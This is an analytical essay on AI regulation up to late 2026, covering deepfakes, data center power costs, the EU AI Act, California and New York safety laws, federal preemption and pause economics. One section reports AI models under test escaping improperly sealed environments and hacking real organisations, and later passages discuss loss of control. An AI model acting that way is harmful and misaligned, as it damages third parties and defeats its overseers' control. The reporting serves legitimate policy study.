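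Some workers have won limits on AI through unions. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now says that studios can't require them to use AI. The contract bound all the major studios at once, so no studio had to fear that another would undercut it. Most office workers have no union that could negotiate such a limit.

### Electricity bills and data centers

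Data centers, which house the computers behind AI, use a great deal of electricity. PJM, the grid operator for 65 million people in the eastern United States, pays power plants in advance to be available. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of these payments for 2025–26 to data centers, and utilities passed the cost on to households. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

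States acted quickly. In June 2025 Oregon required utilities to charge large data centers separately, so that households don't pay for their power lines. Texas made large users pay more of the cost of connecting to the grid. The industry objected partly because developers can build in another state instead. But power costs much less than the chips inside a data center, so AI companies could afford to pay. By February 2026 the Trump administration had reportedly drafted a voluntary compact for them to cover all the costs of generating power for their data centers, according to *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Several of the largest companies signed a similar pledge in March.

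Many towns and counties went further and tried to keep data centers out. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). A town gains from such a rule even if its neighbors allow building, because the noise and construction go elsewhere. The rule helps less with electricity bills, since a data center two counties away may draw on the same grid.

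### Rules for harms that had mostly not happened

The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 as a product-safety law. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The act became law in 2024. Companies that make the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026.

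California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest AI companies must publish a plan for handling such risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

These laws all followed expert warnings rather than disasters, as the rules on gene splicing had. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Unlike Berg, the three company heads continued the work they were warning about.

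The laws also required little beyond what the leading companies had already promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they had agreed to publish safety plans. SB 53 made that promise binding on companies that might otherwise have dropped it. Downs and colleagues call a treaty shallow if it requires little change from what states would have done without it, and SB 53 is shallow in the same sense.

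In the first public dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the plan's wording was ambiguous, Fortune (2026) reports.

### How competition weakened and delayed them

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU's duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American ones. The duties survived, but for their first year the Commission had few powers to enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a plan to rely on alerts from a panel of scientists in the meantime. Models already on the market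 have until August 2027 to comply.

Concern about Europe's competitiveness also delayed the act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and lending. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to move the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027. The same agreement added a ban on AI tools that make sexual deepfakes. The recent Grok scandal had identifiable victims, while few people could name someone wronged by a hiring program.

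In the United States, companies argued that rules would drive them away or help China. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024 after technology leaders warned that companies would leave California. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of mass harm. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

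Alex Bores, the assembly member who sponsored the act, had argued in an article listed in Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve* that the act would counter companies' incentives to release dangerous models. This is the hockey players' argument for a helmet rule. A political fund called Leading the Future took the other side, and one of its leaders said state rules would "slow us in the race against China." Nathan Leamer, who ran the fund's advocacy arm, preferred to let companies move fast and deal with harms in court afterward (BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*). Under his approach, the kind of harm would matter a great deal, since nothing would happen until someone could prove an injury.

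Some companies wanted one national law in place of many state ones. After SB 53 passed, a software trade group called on Congress to adopt a "unified, national framework," according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. DuPont had reasoned similarly about CFCs in 1986.

Congress has so far refused to override the state laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites an estimate that the ban would have blocked at least 200 laws, including some on deepfakes. That November Trump demanded a single federal standard (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republicans then left a block on state AI laws out of a defense bill too (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered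 block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The draft was to leave state laws on child safety and data centers in place, but the order made no such exception for SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The White House also pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to drop their own bills (MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026)). In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, proposed national rules that would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The privacy group EPIC was still fighting such plans in late November (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group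 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, and the Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. Trump's executive order of June 2 instead created a voluntary scheme for testing them before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, got the testing period cut to 30 days and kept the testing voluntary. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the administration is still reluctant to regulate the industry.

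But that same month the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Anthropic was offering a newer Fable model by November. The episode shows that national security can be a reason to limit AI as well as to leave it unregulated.

### When AI agents left their test environments

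On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI's chief executive called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions by two models between July 9 and July 13, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*.

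Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own tests and found three similar cases, the earliest from April (Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Its testers had given the models a common exercise, breaking into another computer to find a hidden piece of text. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet but were not, and the models broke into real organizations, partly by exploiting weak passwords. Two of the three organizations had not noticed.

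The hacks score medium on visibility, since investigators could trace them but most victims in Anthropic's cases couldn't see them. The harm was highly concentrated, because anyone could list the victims, but nobody was physically hurt. The two companies did much of the measuring themselves, and the public knows about Anthropic's cases only because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found.

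The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, days after the second disclosure. The companies voluntarily gave it documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission called a special meeting of its scientific panel on October 9 to discuss models escaping control. It may open formal investigations in December or January, and could fine each company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

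The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models when the hacks happened. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as an open question. The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to close a similar gap in the FDA's powers. The hacks might lead to a similar change in the AI Act, but only if the Commission first fails to enforce the current Act over them.

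When asked about controls after the OpenAI incident, Trump said he didn't want the United States to "come in second to China." *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* suggests that the public reacted mildly because the details came out slowly and were hard to interpret. In August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing scheme without publishing it. Members of Congress did become more willing to regulate AI by September, according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). The coming elections may explain that as well as the hacks do.

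So far the hacks have been a focusing event mainly in Europe, where a law was ready. In past disasters, too, the available proposals mattered as much as the shock.

### What voters stressed in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes this partly to how they capitalized on voters' growing anxiety about AI and technology.

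Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Both may be right, because voters can care about an issue that doesn't change which party they choose. The poll also asked about AI and data centers together, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about chatbots or catastrophes. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think AI mattered mostly through broader worries about the economy, corruption and a government that serves the rich.

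Political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. Two of the pro-regulation groups campaigned against 11 candidates, all of whom lost, though some would probably have lost anyway because it was a landslide year.

### Where AI law follows the historical pattern

The table scores each harm by the definitions used for the fifteen cases. For catastrophes, concentration and physicality describe the harm people expect.

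| Harm | Visibility | Concentration | Physicality | Binding rules by December 2026 | Cost of the rules to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | High | High | Low | US, EU and many states | Low |
| Chatbots and children | Medium | High | High | Several states | Low |
| Job losses | Medium | Low | Low | Almost none | High, if a rule limited replacement |
| Electricity bills | Medium | Low | Low | Several states | Modest |
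| Catastrophes | Low | Medium | High | EU, California, New York | Low |

The concentration of harm explains these cases fairly well, since the two harms with easily identifiable victims quickly led to rules. But the cost to companies fits all five cases, as it did most of the older ones. Job losses and electricity bills have identical scores, but states regulated electricity bills, which AI companies could cheaply pay for.

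Better evidence comes from bills that addressed the same harm at different costs.

| Harm | Stricter proposal | Result | Milder proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children, California | AB 1064 | Vetoed, October 2025 | SB 243 | Signed the same day |
| Catastrophes, California | SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | SB 53 | Signed, September 2025 |
| Catastrophes, New York | RAISE Act as first passed | Governor required changes | RAISE Act as changed | Signed, December 2025 |
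| Hacking with AI, US | Licenses | Dropped, 2026 | Voluntary testing | Ordered, June 2026 |

The kind of harm can't explain these differences, because it is the same within each row. The milder proposals may also have been better written, and Newsom gave reasons other than competition for his vetoes. Still, the harm seems to have put the subject on the agenda, and the cost seems to have determined how strict the rule would be.

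AI law departs from the older pattern in three ways. Deepfakes seldom injure anyone physically, yet the law against them passed almost unanimously, so harm evidently doesn't have to be physical to provoke revulsion. Electricity bills spread a financial loss thinly over many people, and Olson would expect them to put up with it, but a ballot measure lets most of them act by voting, without having to organize. Legislators also adopted rules on AI catastrophes while companies were racing to build the technology, whereas the scientists who accepted limits on gene splicing and mirror bacteria had mostly stopped that work first.

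Europe's willingness to regulate first is more familiar. Its strictest duties mostly affect American companies, and France and Germany objected when they thought the rules would burden their own. Europe had followed the same pattern with CFCs and greenhouse gases.

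## What the record implies for AI catastrophes that have not happened

The European, Californian and New York laws on AI catastrophes cost companies little. Stricter rules would cost more, and the fifteen older cases give some idea of where such rules might last. In those cases, the best predictor of whether rules lasted was whether competitors had a cheap substitute for what they gave up or little use for it. AI risks differ greatly in this respect.

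### Scoring three risks

In an AI-assisted biological attack, someone uses an AI system to help make or spread a dangerous germ. In a loss of control, AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend, and people can no longer stop the systems. In an AI arms race, states rush military AI into use before making it safe, because they fear their rivals will have it first.

The table scores these risks by the same rules as the fifteen cases. None of the disasters has happened, so visibility is low throughout.

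| Predictor | Biological attack | Loss of control | Arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Low | Low | Low |
| Concentration | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Physicality | High | High | Medium |
| Cheap substitute or little use | Yes | No | No |
| Gain from acting alone | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Breaches observable | Partly | Mostly not | Mostly not |

Most AI companies could obey a rule against helping biological attackers at little cost, because they can train a model to refuse a narrow range of requests and still sell nearly everything else it does. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, expects advanced models to be able to guide even modestly funded groups through making a germ more dangerous, assembling its DNA and spreading it through the air. Governments could also require companies that sell custom DNA to check their orders. A country gains from such rules even if others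 don't adopt them, because attackers lose an easy source of help. Outsiders can test a publicly sold model by asking it dangerous questions.

The main weakness is that an attacker needs only one unguarded model. Users can remove the safeguards from any model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are free to download. As with mirror bacteria, a few holdouts could undo most of the protection. These rules would probably last, but they might not prevent an attack.

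Reducing the risk of losing control of AI costs companies more if it means improving models more slowly, because they make money by selling better models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow down anyway. After the Hugging Face hacks, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

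AI developers lack a substitute and a way to check on rivals. Safety research could supply the substitute. If developers learned to build equally capable models that people could reliably control, at little extra cost, they would be in a position like that of refrigerator makers once they had a replacement for CFCs. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, objects that such research would not end the competition, since a controllable AI still gives its owner a commercial and military advantage. This objection applies more strongly to the arms race than to loss of control.

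The arms race lacks all three of the rival predictors. Dasdan uses the drone war in Ukraine to show the pressure on states. Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and expected to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. By one account, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the radio signal or the target is out of range. This gives both sides a reason to build drones that need no radio link. By late 2025 some Ukrainian drones could chase and hit a target without further human involvement once they had locked on to it. Russia and Ukraine had no agreement to limit drones, so we can't tell from the war whether such an agreement would have held. But the scores are close to those for city bombing and submarine warfare, where restraint collapsed even though breaches were easy to see.

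### When pausing alone pays

Suppose a country would lose 100 in an AI catastrophe and 3 by pausing its AI work. If the pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5 percent, the expected loss falls by 5, so the country gains 2. Pausing alone benefits the country only if it cuts the probability by more than 3 percentage points. If rivals take up the work and the pause cuts the probability by only 1 point, the country loses 2.

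Many disagreements about AI are disagreements over these numbers. Someone who counts the lives of future generations might put the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 instead of 100, so that cutting its probability by even 1 point is worth 10. A company counts mainly the losses it would bear itself. If it would bear 10 of the 100 and the whole cost of pausing, a pause would have to cut the probability by more than 30 points for the company to gain from it.

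People also disagree about how much a pause would reduce the risk. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the danger. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the United States probably needs a deal with China.

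Rivals' behavior changes the calculation most. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic argued that a laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less than a joint pause, because its competitors would carry on. Pausing alone could even add to the danger. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, supposed that things had an 80 percent chance of going well if a careful company led the race and a 60 percent chance if another did. With those figures, the careful company's pause would raise the probability of catastrophe by 20 points, and the total loss would be 23 points.

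People disagree just as much about the cost of pausing. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry." Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anyone who regards that outcome as a disaster in itself will put the cost of falling behind far above 3.

Abiri argues that a country need not lose its lead in AI by showing restraint, because such leads don't last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He adds that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD.

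This argument is only partly convincing. If rivals catch up within months, a country that pauses gives up little lasting advantage, but it also gains less safety, because its rivals will soon be able to build whatever it held back. A lead of a few months could also matter more if AI speeds up AI research. And we can learn little from fairly mild environmental rules about how much a country would lose from a long pause. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend: some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. If a policy has almost no downside, almost any cut in the probability of catastrophe makes it worthwhile.

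The same numbers can show when two countries could restrain themselves together. Suppose each country would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the probability of one falls by 1 percentage point if one country pauses and by 6 if both do. The table shows how much one country gains or loses.

| | The other pauses | The other continues |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 3 | −2 |
| This country continues | 1 | 0 |

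Each country does better by pausing if the other pauses, and by continuing if the other continues. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Neither country has to be punished for cheating, because neither wants to cheat, but each has to be confident that the other will pause.

If each pause instead cut the probability by 2 points whatever the other country did, the two countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain 1 by pausing together, but either could gain 2 by letting the other pause alone. Dasdan notes that a formal model of the AI race produces a prisoner's dilemma for some values and an assurance game for others. If a single reckless developer could cause the catastrophe, the first pause achieves little and the last achieves a great deal, which makes an assurance game more likely.

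### Comparisons with older technologies

Every army could understand the rule "no gas", but Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" would be much less clear, because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for jobs as ordinary as predicting when a truck will need repairs. They compare it to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. States never made that promise, but they did ban some industrial products, such as exploding bullets. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think states could limit particular military uses of AI. They also think a ban on a new weapon works better if it depends on the weapon's purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers does, because nobody can predict the technical details.

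Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (RAND, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that governments have controlled physical things much more successfully than knowledge or software. US export controls failed to stop encryption algorithms from spreading, and free-speech law made some of the controls legally doubtful. Nuclear controls worked better because they concentrated on uranium, plutonium, tests and missiles.

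Vermeer thinks an international agency like the one for nuclear energy might work if dangerous AI needs scarce resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely available, he thinks the rules for genetic engineering would be a better guide. He warns that a moratorium without agreement on the risks is unlikely to succeed. An open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause, and even many of its signers ignored it.

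Dasdan compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. The table condenses his ratings, which are his own judgments.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Source of the advantage | Mainly military | Mainly military | Military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military uses | Partly possible | Partly possible | Not possible |
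| Verification | Inspections for chemical weapons only | Materials are observable | Difficult, but large-scale computing is partly observable |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Stigma and prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High for the best models, lower for copying them |
| Time available to agree on rules | Decades | Decades | Possibly less |

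On most of these dimensions, AI looks harder to control than the weapons. Dasdan considers the overlap between AI's economic and military uses the greatest obstacle, because a country that gave up military AI would also have to give up much of its productivity.

Dasdan's comparison is too pessimistic for some risks because it compares a whole field of technology with particular weapons. Chemistry as a whole has no substitute either, but states still gave up poison gas. Similarly, an agreement to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons would not restrict AI in the rest of the economy. The comparison is more useful for loss of control, where the danger may come from AI's general ability rather than any one use.

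The older examples are more encouraging within a single country. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes proposals that AI developers be required to show that certain risks are below a set level, as nuclear operators must. The 1938 drug law placed a similar requirement on every company selling new drugs in the United States, but no national law can bind every competitor in an international AI race.

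### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company needed time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees were also moving to projects such as alignment.

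In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as neither possible nor desirable. But he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can probably make up most of the time. Anthropic also promised not to use each new leading model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days after training. Lifland's group expects this wait to matter more. If Anthropic kept it up, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

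Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and by 3.5 to 5 months. All these estimates are very uncertain. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car speeding through fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour when it should stop.

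The delay is real restraint if Anthropic could otherwise have started training in November, but it seems to have cost the company little. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected a large loss.

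Amodei also believes careful companies can gain by acting alone. Some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in it. This could plausibly spread practices that take little time or money, but a company afraid of falling behind is less likely to copy a long delay.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay changed anything. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

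### Whether a smaller disaster would help

Some people who want stricter AI rules expect them to come after a "warning shot," a disaster bad enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. Vermeer thinks a moratorium might succeed if an incident made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks.

The Hugging Face hacks had some effect of this kind on people inside the industry. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he felt the breach "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause its model training. Amodei says he came to favor slowing down for two reasons, the hacks and how much AI had begun to speed up AI research. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international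 effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. The statement says intense competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the race to argue that a warning would change little. In the model, a catastrophe harms a competitor equally whether it leads or follows. If a company thinks the probability of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins, a warning that doubles the harm it expects from a catastrophe, from 100 to 200, raises its expected loss from 20 to 40 whether it wins or loses, so its reason to race is unchanged. If it thinks the probability is 10 percent if it wins and 20 percent if its rival does, the same warning makes it race harder, because winning now reduces its expected loss by 20 instead of 10.

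The argument holds if someone is certain to finish the race. But a warning can matter if a pause can prevent the catastrophe, not just change who causes it. In the earlier example, a country whose pause cut the probability by 1 point lost 2 by pausing. If a warning convinced it that the catastrophe would do 400 in damage instead of 100, the same pause would be worth 4, and the country would gain by pausing. In the model, a severe enough warning could also lead governments to change the payoffs, for example by making companies liable for the damage.

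A disaster could also produce bad rules. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that governments might respond minimally, unseriously or in a way that backfires, as many did to covid. Older disasters provide some support. After the *Titanic* sank, an American law required ships to carry more lifeboats. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, an already unstable passenger ship that had recently added boats and rafts, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died.

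People may not agree that an event was a warning. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that some people are unconvinced by evidence that convinces others. *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already understand what it would mean. This fits Birkland's finding that earthquakes led to talk of prevention partly because experts had proposals ready. So a smaller AI disaster would probably lead to useful rules only if someone had already written them and they were cheap enough to pass. The first AI catastrophe might also be too large to recover from.

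Governments don't have to wait for an AI catastrophe before they regulate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that calls for more evidence helped to delay rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. They want early AI rules to make companies and governments look for and study risks. Such rules would be fairly cheap and would make harms more visible before anyone had to decide on a stricter limit.

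### What outsiders could check

An assurance game is easy to solve if each side can see that the other has paused. This is difficult with AI, because a missile guided by advanced software can look like one without it. Inspectors could examine the software, but a state could change it after they left. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting things that are easier to see. For instance, states worried about swarms of small armed drones could ban all small armed drones, whether or not AI controls them.

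Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialized chips in large data centers, which are physical, like the uranium and missiles in Vermeer's nuclear example. Governments could track where the chips go, register the largest data centers and limit how much computing anyone may use to train a model. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. In 2020 the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the use of American manufacturing equipment. Scharre and Lamberth warn that such controls can also push a country to build its own chip industry, which would make later controls harder.

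Chip tracking would show how much computing a country has, but not how the country uses it. Electricity use is an even less direct clue because, as Dasdan notes, a country could attribute it to cryptocurrency or ordinary cloud services. Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit on the computing used for training. If developers needed half as much computing each year to train an equally capable model, then after three years a training run at the limit would produce a model that had once required eight times the limit. The limit would have to keep falling to restrict the same capabilities.

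Outsiders can't tell from a company's chips and electricity use whether it is keeping a promise like Anthropic's 14-day wait, because a model uses similar computers whatever research it is doing. Amodei proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Amodei says a White House accord recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just occasional decisions to slow down.

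Evaluators could make it easier for American companies to trust one another, especially if a law required all the companies to give them the same access. They would be much harder to arrange between the United States and China, because an evaluator who can see enough to confirm a pause can also see the methods a rival would most like to copy. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it would depend on each side choosing to report its own. Tracking chips and data centers therefore looks like a more practical way to verify a limit on training between the two countries, even though it would miss much of what happens inside them.
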